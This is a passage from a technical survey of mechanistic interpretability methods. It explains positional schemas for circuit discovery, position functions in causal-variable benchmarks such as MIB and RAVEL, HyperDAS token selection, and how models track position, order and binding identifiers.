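Take two year prompts, "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and "The Black Plague lasted from the year 1347 to the year 13". Suppose the tokenizer makes every word one token and splits the years in two. The prompts then have 12 and 13 tokens, and the subject has one token in the first and two in the second. These are invented scores for a head's value edge from the subject to the last token:

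| Subject | Real edges | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | 2 → 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Black Plague | 2 → 13, 3 → 13 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.8 |

The abstract edge's score is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. Averaging by token number would instead give three unrelated edges, 2 → 12, 2 → 13 and 3 → 13, which would all rank lower, with scores of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.35 (if unmatched edges score 0).

To test the circuit, the researcher maps it back to each sentence. If the abstract circuit contains this edge, the circuit for the first sentence includes 2 → 12, and the circuit for the second includes both 2 → 13 and 3 → 13. The researcher then replaces the signal on every edge outside the sentence's circuit and checks whether the model gives the same answer. The number of real edges varies with the length of the spans, so Haklay and colleagues report the average number over sentences.

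A schema doesn't distinguish between positions within a span. "War" has one pair of positions within the subject, while "Black Plague" has three: 2 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 3. A single abstract edge covers all three, so the circuit doesn't separately show when a head brings information about "Black" to "Plague". Summing scores within a span can also cause both earlier errors on a smaller scale. If the two tokens of a subject score +0.7 and −0.7, the abstract edge scores 0. A four-token phrase also adds up more scores than a one-token name, which may inflate its total. Shorter spans reduce these problems, but fewer sentences will then fit the schema.

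### Smaller circuits for the same behaviour

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with 500 examples for finding the circuit and another 500 for testing it:

| Task | Models | What replaces the signal on other edges | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | The same sentence structure with three unrelated names | Logit difference between the two names |
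| Later year | GPT-2 small | The same prompt with a start year ending in "01" | Probability of valid minus invalid years |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Llama-3-8B | Averages over 16 examples of different kinds | Logit difference between the two professions |

The year task excludes Llama-3-8B because of how that model splits years into tokens. The bias task uses 33 templates from Winobias, a set of sentences for testing how models interpret pronouns. In one example, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete a sentence stating who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B chose the stereotypical profession in 64.8% of such prompts. The experiment used only the prompts it got wrong, because the purpose was to find the components behind the bias. For the other two tasks, the dataset contains only prompts that the model answers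 correctly.

The study uses two measures of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's value of M divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts for which the circuit and the full model have the same top token. Haklay and colleagues prefer hard faithfulness because it measures what the model writes.

In the year task, circuits with positions were about as faithful as circuits without them but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. In the other tasks, the positional circuits also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes. Some of this advantage follows from how the circuits are defined. A circuit without positions can include an edge at one token only by including it at all of them, so in a 12-token prompt it may need 12 copies where the positional circuit needs one. The comparison is still fair because positional circuits do avoid those extra copies,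 but a smaller edge count doesn't always reflect a simpler mechanism.

On the bias task, soft faithfulness first fell sharply and then rose as the circuits grew. Near the low point, the circuits often chose the correct profession, although the full model had answered all of these prompts wrongly. The effect was stronger in circuits with positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers and that the balance between them shifts as the circuit grows, but they did not examine individual components. A researcher who chose one circuit size in advance could easily mistake a circuit that produces the correct answer for one that produces the bias.

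### Schemas written by a language model

Writing a schema takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write schemas. Claude wrote one for each of three groups of five examples, then combined them into a single schema. It then used the combined schema to divide each of the 15 examples. It had up to three attempts per example and received a description of the error after each failure. If it still failed on 20% or more of the examples, the process started again. Claude then applied the finished schema to the whole dataset, one prompt at a time.

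Claude's schema may make sense to a reader and still not fit the way the studied model works. In a second version, Claude therefore also received a saliency mask for each example, which marks the tokens with the most influence on the studied model's answer. The score of a token combines its input vector e_t with the gradient:

s(t) = ‖e_t · ∇M‖

A softmax turns the scores of a prompt's n tokens into shares that add up to 1, and the mask marks each token whose share is above 1/n. In a 12-token prompt, the threshold is 8.3%. If tokens with the same role are marked in many examples, Claude has to give that role its own span.

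The difference is clearest in the year task. The hand-written schema and the schema with masks both split the start year into two spans, one for the first two digits and one for the last two. Without masks, Claude put all four digits into one span, and the resulting circuit was less faithful than the others at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones. The lower faithfulness at small sizes fits earlier findings that GPT-2's attention heads attend to the last two digits. With a single span for the year, a circuit can't include the edges from those digits without also including the matching edges from the first two, which use up part of a small circuit's limited number of edges.

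Overall, the masks improved Claude's schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from hand-written schemas. For the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the hand-written one in the main comparison. The hand-written schema for that task is based on the roles that parts of the sentence play in GPT-2 small, and these roles may be different in another model. Over all trials in Llama-3-8B, however, the three kinds of schema did not clearly differ.

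Claude applied the schemas better in some runs than in others. An application is valid if the spans are in the right order and every token belongs to exactly one of them. In the best of three runs for each task, 92–100% of applications were valid, and a human agreed with 82–100% of the labelled spans. In the worst run, only 48.1% of applications were valid. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B never met the required standard, though newer models would probably do better. The pipeline drops invalid examples, up to 10% of a dataset, so it still filters the sentences somewhat. It keeps examples with valid but wrong labels, because no automatic check can detect them.

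### Why the two name orders need separate circuits

A schema's spans must come in the same order in every example. Information flows only from left to right, so an edge from the indirect object to the subject can exist in "Mary and John" but not in "John and Mary". Haklay and colleagues therefore divided the indirect-object sentences into two datasets, one for each order of the names, and wrote a schema for each. Their main results come from sentences with the indirect object first. A schema that put both names in a single span could cover both orders, but it would mix the signals from the name the model should output and the name it should rule out. The researchers also split the bias sentences by whether the correct profession comes first or second.

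Later evidence suggests that for GPT-2 small this division is more than a technical necessity. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, so they didn't have to line up tokens or average over sentences. Their method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it looks for the signals that make the head attend to a particular token. A signal is one earlier component's output along one direction. The method removes the most influential signals until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the search on the components that produced them. It needs only one run of the model per prompt.

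Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and the 15 sentence templates made no visible difference within them. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the answer, received different signals for the two orders, and those at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions. When the indirect object came second, the head found it through a signal that marks the second item of a pair. When the indirect object came first, the head relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

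In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the circuits clustered by the wording of the template. Separating the two name orders would therefore not be enough to get uniform circuits from that model, and the right way to divide a dataset depends on the model. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the clusters. Franco and colleagues found reliable descriptions for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 50% in Pythia-160M.

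Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from tokens of different frequency. The circuits contained different edges, but edges specific to one frequency range also improved performance on the others, and patched states were interchangeable between ranges in all but the smallest model. Repeated searches on the same frequency range also gave different circuits. So if two schemas or two name orders produce different sets of edges, that alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The opposing signals at the same head in GPT-2 small are stronger evidence. Exchanging those signals between the two orders would be a more direct test, since it would show whether the head still finds the indirect object.

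### One schema can still mix several mechanisms

Researchers can't use faithfulness to determine whether the examples under one schema share a mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, no worse than the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit.

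Even within one task, the circuit can depend on an object's position in the prompt. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B that had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The further apart two objects were in the list, the less their circuits overlapped. A label such as "queried object" would give the first and eighth objects the same role, although the model seems to process them differently.

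Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples before looking for a circuit. They compute the edge scores for each example separately, cluster examples with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether each circuit works on the other clusters. Researchers could combine this with a schema, which would give examples of different lengths comparable scores for each span. The addition problems in this study still have single-token numbers and answers, so they don't show whether longer numbers would form their own clusters.

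### What makes a good schema?

There is no accepted standard for a good schema. Haklay and colleagues judge schemas by how faithful a circuit of a given size is, but a schema can do well on this measure without matching the units the model uses. In the year task, the better schema also depends on the size of the circuit. Haklay and colleagues leave general principles for designing schemas to future work, along with schemas whose spans can change order.

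Some comparisons allow only very broad spans. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how models that accept both text and images answer the same question about a list of words and about a picture. They divided each prompt into the data, the question and the last token. The question's tokens match in both versions, but words in the list don't correspond one-to-one with patches of the image, so they ignored position when comparing components within the data. After correcting for chance, the text and image circuits shared 12% of their components at the question and 38% at the last token, but almost none in the data. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer between the two circuits had little effect, while swapping the parts that process the data did much more damage, so three broad spans were enough to locate the difference.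 Within each format, they still used one-word answers and dropped every prompt that didn't fit a fixed template.

Schemas can in principle handle names of any length, but the experiments barely tested this. The names in the indirect-object sentences and the professions in the bias task were single tokens, and the nouns in the year prompts all had the same number of tokens. The sentences differed in length mainly because of the phrases around these words, such as "went to the store" and "had a long argument". "Black Plague" illustrates how a schema could handle subjects of different lengths, but the year dataset does not mix one-token and two-token subjects.

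Longer names would be a harder test, because the last token of a name often has a different function from the earlier ones. A single span for the whole name would hide that difference, so a schema could use one span for the last token and another for everything before it. For a one-token name, the earlier span would be empty, which the validity rules allow. Researchers could then check whether the circuit still gives the right answer for long names without the earlier span.

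## Can the position be chosen afresh for each input?

A schema labels every part of a prompt because a circuit can pass through any of them. To test a single variable, researchers only need to know where it is in each input. They can write a rule to pick out the token, train a second network to pick it, or intervene at every position at once.

### Rules written by hand

In the half of the MIB benchmark about finding causal variables, participants can submit any position function as a Python script. For most of their own baselines, Mueller and colleagues used the better of two hand-picked positions at each layer.

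Their multiple-choice questions need such a rule because they differ in length. The causal model first finds the order, meaning the correct option's place in the list (1 to 4), and then looks up the letter at that place. Suppose the base question is about the colour of salmon and lists A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink, while the source lists E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white. Pink is correct, so the order is 4 in the base and 3 in the source. A swap that moves only the order should change the model's answer from D to C, the third letter in the base, whereas a swap that moves the finished answer should change it to F.

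The two positions here are the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option, which is "D" in the base and "F" in the source. For the carry in two-digit addition, they are the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. These are the interchange intervention accuracies in percent:

| Variable | Model | DAS, best layer | DAS, average over layers | Whole vector, best layer |
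|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, object colours | Gemma-2 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 91 | 77 | 68 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 78 | 99 |
| Order, school science | Gemma-2 | 88 | 76 | 74 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 84 | 74 | 72 |
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 35 | 31 | 35 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 65 | 54 | 45 |

The scores for the order variable are averages over three kinds of pairs. In one kind, only the letters change, so an intervention that does nothing gives the right answer on those pairs and would score about 33% overall. DAS scores far higher, even on the school-science questions, which come from a real test and share no token-level template. This is good evidence that a variable can be found without fixing the length of the prompt. In Gemma-2, DAS located the order at the correct option's letter in the middle layers and then at the last token.

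The rule requires the researcher to know the right answer to every question. It also makes sense only for questions the model gets right, since a model that wrongly chose B would presumably keep the order at "B". The benchmark avoids the second problem by discarding wrong answers.

### Why the carry scores are low

Mueller and colleagues think that Gemma-2 scores lower on the carry because it splits numbers into digits, so the same rule picks out only the ones digit of the second number. But Gemma-2 is also worse at addition, and a model that often fails may follow a less regular procedure even when it succeeds. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model that splits numbers into digits and adds as well as Llama-3.1.

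Even a perfect position function can't make up for badly chosen pairs. In half of the carry pairs, the source has a different carry from the base but keeps much else the same. One such pair has the base 17 + 75 = 92 and the source 11 + 71 = 82. Changing the base's carry to 0 makes its leading digit 1 + 7 = 8 and its answer 82. Copying the source's finished leading digit, also 8, gives 82 as well, so the answer can't be used to tell the two changes apart.

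On pairs like these, the carry seemed to appear at Llama-3.1's last token in the middle layers. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the swap probably moved the tens digit of the answer. On random pairs, where the two hypotheses predict different answers, they call the result a total failure.

### Details of the rule

A rule also has to cover words that don't match tokens one to one. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) aligns templates in several languages. When a template slot takes several tokens, the study intervenes on one pooled vector for the whole span. In French, "que" and "il" fill separate slots but merge into the single token "qu'il", so the study tests both slots' interventions at that token.

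Mistakes in a position function can be hard to notice because the code still runs. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, records one position for the base sentence and one for the source. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's released code passes these two positions in swapped order. The swap has no effect on the ten tasks where the positions coincide, but on the other 19 the code reads the wrong token in 12% to 100% of the training pairs.

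The error made some methods look much worse than they are. One simple method swaps along the direction between the average states of two classes. With the error, its median score on the 19 tasks was 0.58 to 0.78 of the score for swapping the whole vector, across five Pythia models. After the correction, it was 0.96 to 0.98. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering stayed at 0.12 to 0.36, so the error doesn't explain their low scores. The error would not have shown up if all the prompts had been the same length.

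Luck may also account for part of the best score when many layers and positions are tried. Chang and colleagues reduce this risk in PLOT with separate sets of pairs for matching the sites, choosing among them, and testing the choice. PLOT records how swapping each variable of the causal model changes the output over many pairs, and does the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a token, a layer or part of a vector. It then matches variables to sites with similar effects using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement.

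In Gemma-2, restricting DAS to the sites that PLOT selected gave nearly the same accuracy on the multiple-choice task in about a twentieth of the time. But PLOT chooses one set of sites for the whole dataset. If a site is "the correct option's letter", someone still has to write a rule that finds that letter in each question.

### What the shared task changed

A 2025 competition based on MIB could have tested better position functions. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that participants could again supply a script that chose the tokens for each input. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, and both methods it submitted extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. The advance was therefore in how a method reads a vector, and the competition provides little evidence about how to choose the vector's position.

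On the task of separating a city's attributes in Llama-3.1, the new methods raised the best-layer scores from 83% to 89% for the continent, from 64% to 79% for the country and from 70% to 79% for the language. The team submitted one of the two methods for the carry, and it scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may itself learn the variable rather than find it in the model, and call for more controls.

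Hand-picked positions were still in use in November 2026. To compare their new method with DAS, Muratore and Mathis took the best of MIB's fixed positions at each layer. They ran most of these tests only once. At the one site where they repeated it three times, scores varied by about ±0.9 percentage points, so large differences are unlikely to be noise.

### Separating the attributes of a name

The attribute task comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. Every entity has several attributes, which for a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The aim is to find a part of the model's state that carries one attribute without the others.

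Suppose the source is "Tokyo is a large city" and the researcher wants to move only the continent. If the base is "Paris is in the continent of", the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". The benchmark scores both requirements:

- Cause is the share of swaps that change the answer when the prompt asks for the targeted attribute.
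- Iso is the share of swaps that leave the answer alone when the prompt asks for another attribute.
- Disentangle is the average of the two.

An intervention that does nothing has a Cause of about 0% and an Iso of 100%, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. Swapping the whole vector scores lower, about 40% in Llama-2-7B, because it changes all the attributes together.

Some source sentences come from Wikipedia, so the name can appear anywhere and a constant position is impossible. Huang and colleagues followed the usual convention and used the last token of the name. On new entities, ordinary DAS scored 56.5% and multi-task DAS (MDAS), which they trained on both requirements at once, scored 60.1%. On new prompt templates, the scores were 57.3% and 65.6%. Huang and colleagues call using only the last token a simplification and expect the best methods to use other tokens as well.

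### How HyperDAS pairs tokens

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens. The network receives a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and can attend to the studied model's internal states on both prompts. It computes a single vector from these inputs to summarise what to look for, and uses that vector to choose both the tokens and the subspace. The studied model's weights stay frozen.

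The network chooses tokens by filling in a matrix G. Each row is a base token and each column a source token, with an extra column for leaving the base token alone. The weights in a row add up to 1. Here is an invented matrix for the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris":

| Base token | I | love | Paris | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vie | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| nna | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
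| is | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| in | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

During training, each base token b receives a blend of its own state and the source's states:

h̃(b) = G(b, no change) · h_base(b) + Σ_c G(b, c) · h_source(c)

For "nna", the blend is mostly the state at "Paris". HyperDAS then applies the usual subspace formula, with h̃(b) in place of the source vector. The subspace has 128 dimensions, compared with the model's 4,096. It also depends on the summary vector, which HyperDAS uses to reflect a learned matrix R′ and get the matrix R for each pair.

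Blending makes the choice of tokens differentiable, so gradient descent can train it. But it also allows one source token to spread over the whole base prompt. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues add a sparsity loss. With C source tokens and S_c as the total of column c:

L_sparse = (1/C) · Σ_c (S_c if S_c > 1, otherwise 0)

The "Paris" column sums to 0.35 + 0.85 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 1.43 and the other two source columns stay below 1, so the loss is 1.43 / 3, or about 0.48. The weight of this loss is zero for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.5.

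For the final test, HyperDAS turns the weights into yes-or-no choices by keeping a pair only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column. In the example, it keeps only the pair "nna" and "Paris". "Vie" also has some weight on "Paris", but less than "nna" does. Under this rule, a prompt can have several pairs, but no token can appear in more than one.

### Higher scores than a fixed token

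Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS at the last token of the name in Llama-3-8B. They trained a separate HyperDAS network for each type of entity and used the best layer between 10 and 15 for every method. Averaging their Cause and Iso scores gives these Disentangle scores in percent, with the published averages in the last row:

| Entity type | MDAS, fixed last token | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
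|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

Standard HyperDAS beats the fixed token on every type, although most of the gain comes from cities and verbs. It used more than one token in 53% of cases. That alone doesn't show that attributes are spread over the pieces of a name, because when the source name is a single token like "Paris", any second token pair has to take its source state from outside the name.

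It is also unclear how much choosing the position contributes to the higher scores, because HyperDAS adapts the subspace to each pair as well. When Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method, the score on cities fell from 82.4% to 76.1% if the network could no longer attend to the studied model's states, and to 49.1% if it swapped entire vectors. They did not test a version that adapts the subspace but always uses the last token, which would have measured the effect of choosing the position.

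HyperDAS takes about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one attribute. It can use less memory when there are many attributes, since one network handles them all. For the benchmark's 23 attributes, Sun and colleagues estimate 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110 GB for MDAS.

### Does HyperDAS find the variable or steer the model?

A network that can choose where to intervene might get a high score by finding a token from which it can push the model towards the desired answer, even if the model doesn't normally keep the variable there. To address this, Sun and colleagues try to limit what the network can do.

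One problem was that HyperDAS had access to the attribute queried in the base prompt. If the prompt is about Vienna's country and the network has to move only the latitude, the right answer is still "Austria". The network could therefore score perfectly by making no change whenever the two attributes differed, without finding a subspace for the latitude. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hide the attribute and everything after it in the base prompt, so the network can neither read those tokens nor select them. A high Iso score then has to come from the subspace.

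The mask has the side effect of ruling out the last token in prompts that end soon after naming the attribute. In the late layers, the information is often at that token. This may partly explain some odd choices at layer 29, where HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data, or to the word "is" after the name. Nobody had previously found attributes stored at such punctuation, so these choices look more like steering than finding where the attribute is stored. At layer 15, where the scores peak, HyperDAS mostly chose the name itself in both prompts.

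The sparsity loss and the final one-to-one choice guard against another kind of steering. Sun and colleagues trained three versions on occupations, one with no sparsity loss, one with a moderate amount and one with too much. All three scored about 94% with blended states. Without the loss, the network copied the last token of the source name to most of the base prompt. With too much, it mixed nearly all the source's states together. Both of these versions failed once each token was limited to one partner, so the blended score could not distinguish a precise intervention from a diffuse one.

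The symmetric version tests the objection more directly. If a token holds the variable, researchers should be able to both read and write the variable there. In three-token city names, standard HyperDAS read from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but tended to write to the second-to-last token in the base prompt. Sun and colleagues trained the symmetric version by randomly swapping the two prompts' roles when the network compares their tokens. This version favoured the last token for both reading and writing.

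Symmetry lowered the average from 84.7% to 76.9%, mostly because of verbs, whose Cause score fell from 93.0% to 42.3%. Without verbs, the averages are 81.8% for standard HyperDAS, 80.5% for the symmetric version and 75.6% for MDAS. So on the other four types, HyperDAS keeps most of its advantage over the fixed token when reading and writing have to follow the same rule, which is some of the best evidence that it does more than steer.

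Besides the difficulty with verbs, the symmetric version did poorly when Sun and colleagues trained one network on all five types together. It scored only 54.8%, not much better than doing nothing, while the standard version reached 80.7%. The symmetric network rarely changed an answer, with Cause scores between 2.0% and 21.6%, so it may have failed to train well.

The test also lets the network exploit familiar names, because the training data includes all 3,552 cities and only the test prompts are new. A test on unseen cities, as in one of RAVEL's original settings, would be stricter. Researchers could also assign continents to cities at random and train HyperDAS to move those false values. A high score on unseen cities would then show that the method can create the variable it is supposed to find.

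### Intervening at every position

Researchers can avoid choosing a position by joining all the vectors in a layer into one long vector. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did this with a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The prompt "X+Y+Z=" always has six tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers, so the long vector has 4,608. They used DAS to search it for a 256-dimensional subspace, which could draw on any of the six positions.

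The experiment tested seven hypotheses at every layer, namely that the subspace holds one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Each number could be found separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total could be found. Between those layers, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, which makes sense in a model that processes text from left to right.

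The hypothesis about the total scored 100% at every layer, even before the model had added anything. It is bound to succeed, because replacing everything that affects the answer with the source's values produces the source's total. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it as a baseline.

A partial sum can also seem to exist before the model has computed it. Suppose a layer still stores X and Y at separate positions, each as a single number. The base has X = 1 and Y = 2, and the source has X = 6 and Y = 3. A subspace across both positions can capture their sum without capturing either number. Swapping the source's value into that subspace raises both base numbers by 3, to 4 and 5. They now add up to 9, as in the source, so later layers produce the answer the hypothesis predicts, even though no position held the sum at the time of the swap. Real models store numbers in more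 complicated ways, so this may not happen in GPT-2, but we can't rule it out from the score alone.

No single hypothesis fitted the middle layers well, so Pîslar and colleagues let the causal model vary by input, such as adding X and Y first for some sums and leaving them separate for others. They measured which pairs of inputs worked under each hypothesis, then assigned each hypothesis as many inputs as it could explain at a chosen accuracy. They assigned the remaining inputs to the trivial model.

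They also applied this to a second version of GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate logical formulas. At layer 10, some single hypotheses explained no more than half of the 64 possible inputs perfectly, while a combination of two explained 75%. They used the measured results to decide which hypothesis to apply to each input, which gives a combination an advantage over a hypothesis fixed in advance. The combination would be more convincing if a simple property of the inputs, such as the size of X, predicted which hypothesis applied.

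Intervening at every position still requires prompts of constant length. The matrix R has 768 columns for each position, so a matrix trained on six tokens has no columns for a seventh. Padding the shorter prompts would make the sizes match, but the third block of columns would then apply to a plus sign in one prompt and the second half of a number in another. The logical formulas all have 15 tokens for the same reason. HyperDAS can handle prompts of different lengths because it applies the same R at every token it selects.

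## Does a fixed layout hide what the model is tracking?

A researcher can patch the right token and still misdescribe the information that the patch moved. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" is token 4, the second name in the sentence, and the word "John". The model could store any of these three facts to refer back to that token later. If every sentence in the dataset has the same layout, the second name is always token 4, so patching between these sentences can't show whether the model stores the token's position or the order of the names.

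### Why more pairs don't help

Suppose a list gives each person a clause of four tokens, as in "Ann has tea, Joe has jam, …". The k-th name is then always at token p = 4k − 3. One causal model stores k and looks up the object in the k-th clause. Another stores p and looks up the object in the clause that starts at token p. For any base and source inputs, taking k from the source selects the same clause as taking p, so both models predict the same answer. Their interchange intervention accuracies are therefore identical on any set of base-source pairs.

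Names are easier to separate from position and order because researchers usually draw them at random. But the separation works best if the base and the source contain the same name in different places.

An invented example shows which changes to the source help. The base is "Ann has tea, Joe has jam, Sue has pie, Tim has rum. What does Ann have?", and the unpatched answer is "tea". The source has the same four names but different objects, and it asks what Joe has. Suppose the last token holds a pointer to the clause with the answer. The researcher copies that token's state from the source into the base, at a layer where the model hasn't yet looked up the object. The new answer depends on what the pointer contains:

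| Change to the source | Joe's place in the source | Token position | Distance back from the end | Order | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token 5, second | jam | jam | jam | jam |
| Joe and Sue swap places | Token 9, third | pie | pie | pie | jam |
| "As we know," before the list | Token 9, second | pie | jam | jam | jam |
| Swap, and filler before the list | Token 13, third | rum | pie | pie | jam |
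| Swap, and filler after the list | Token 9, third | pie | jam | pie | jam |

Swapping the people separates the name from everything else. Adding filler before the list separates token position from order and distance, but not order from distance, because the list and the question move together. Adding filler between the list and the question separates order from distance. Across the last two rows, each hypothesis gives a different pair of answers. If the patch had moved the finished answer instead of a pointer, the output would be one of the source's objects.

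### The position signal in GPT-2 small

The indirect-object circuit contains a pointer of this kind. Its S-Inhibition heads steer the later Name Mover heads away from the subject, and Wang and colleagues tested whether they do this by name or by place. They patched the outputs of these heads from altered sentences into the original ones and measured the logit difference:

| Repeated name in the source | Same place in the opening clause as in the base | The other place |
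|---|---|---|
| The base's subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The base's indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means that the model now prefers the subject. Two separate effects roughly add up to these numbers:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · place + 0.99 · name

In this formula, place is 1 in the first column of numbers and −1 in the second, and name is 1, 0 or −1 from the top row to the bottom. When both are inverted, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. Its average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Place therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, although both have an effect.

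The place signal comes from the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching those heads from sentences with the subject in the other place produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with a different subject in the same place produced less than 8% of that drop.

The meaning of "place" is less clear. A longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged, which rules out absolute token position. Wang and colleagues expect that the signal is mostly a relative pointer, the distance from the second mention of the subject back to the first, but they say they don't have a complete answer. Their test can't distinguish distance from order. In the example sentence, making the subject the first name instead of the second also increases the distance from 6 tokens to 8, and a longer opening changes neither the order nor the distance.

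Adding words between "store" and the second "John" would change the distance without changing the order. The signal reportedly also works when patched between templates with different distances, which would favour order. Franco and colleagues found that one head in this model uses a signal for the second item of a pair, which also fits order better. But the model could use both order and distance.

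### Three ways to complete a docstring

The same problem arose in a study of a small four-layer transformer that completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe what a function does. The docstrings in the study describe a function's arguments in the order they appear in its definition. If a function has the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The model predicted the correct name in about 75% of cases.

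At least three algorithms give this answer. The model could find "size" in the definition and copy the argument after it. It could count that this is the third line and copy the third argument. Or it could exclude the arguments it has already described and favor the earliest remaining one. The researchers couldn't distinguish these algorithms with the original prompts, and were fairly sure the model used at least the first two to some degree. To isolate the first, they added extra arguments to the definition, so that counting and exclusion no longer led to the right name. The model was still right in 56% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing.

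They also found that positional information can come from an earlier head's output rather than from the position vectors added to the model's input. One head has to attend to the most recently described argument. Swapping the position vectors of the two described arguments hardly changed its attention, but swapping an earlier head's attention patterns at those two positions reversed it. The earlier head attends mainly to the start of the text, and this attention weakens at later tokens, so its output indicates roughly how far along each token is. A test that changes only the position vectors would miss this source of positional information.

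### Counting words of different lengths

When every word is one token, counting words and counting tokens give almost the same number. An informal experiment on GPT-2 small separated the two counts by using words of one to three tokens. Each prompt had a fixed opening of 19 tokens followed by seven random English words. A linear probe read the state after layer 3 at each word's last token and predicted the word's place among the seven. The training and test prompts used different words.

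Among words that ended at the same token position, the probe's predictions still tended towards the correct word number. This tendency was clearest for the first few words and much weaker for later ones. GPT-2 small therefore seems to encode something about word order beyond token position.

The evidence is tentative, though. The experiment didn't balance the positions, so later words tended to be at later positions, and the probe may have relied on position. It may also have used the space at the start of a token. A last token that begins with a space is a complete one-token word, which makes a higher word number more likely at a given position. The experiment also didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe found.

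### Binding identifiers

Models need to track which entity goes with which attribute, a problem known as binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short passages about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. They propose that the model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, a binding ID, and answers a question about Bob by finding the attribute with Bob's label. In their main task, each name and country is a single token and the layout is fixed.

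To test whether the model finds a name by its position, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information that attention uses in LLaMA-30B, moving the two names step by step until the names had traded places. The log probabilities of the answers hardly changed. They changed slightly when the attributes were moved instead, which Feng and Steinhardt put down to a general preference for attributes that come later. This is good evidence that the label is in the state itself. It doesn't show how the model made the label, because the model could have derived it from token position or order before the intervention.

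The labels behave like vectors that the model adds to its representation of each name. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states of names mentioned second over 500 samples and subtracted the average for names mentioned first. Because the names were random, this difference contains almost nothing about any particular name. They then added the difference to the first name's state and subtracted it from the second's. Measured against the original facts, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%, because the model now matched each person with the other's city. Doing the same to the countries as well as the names restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

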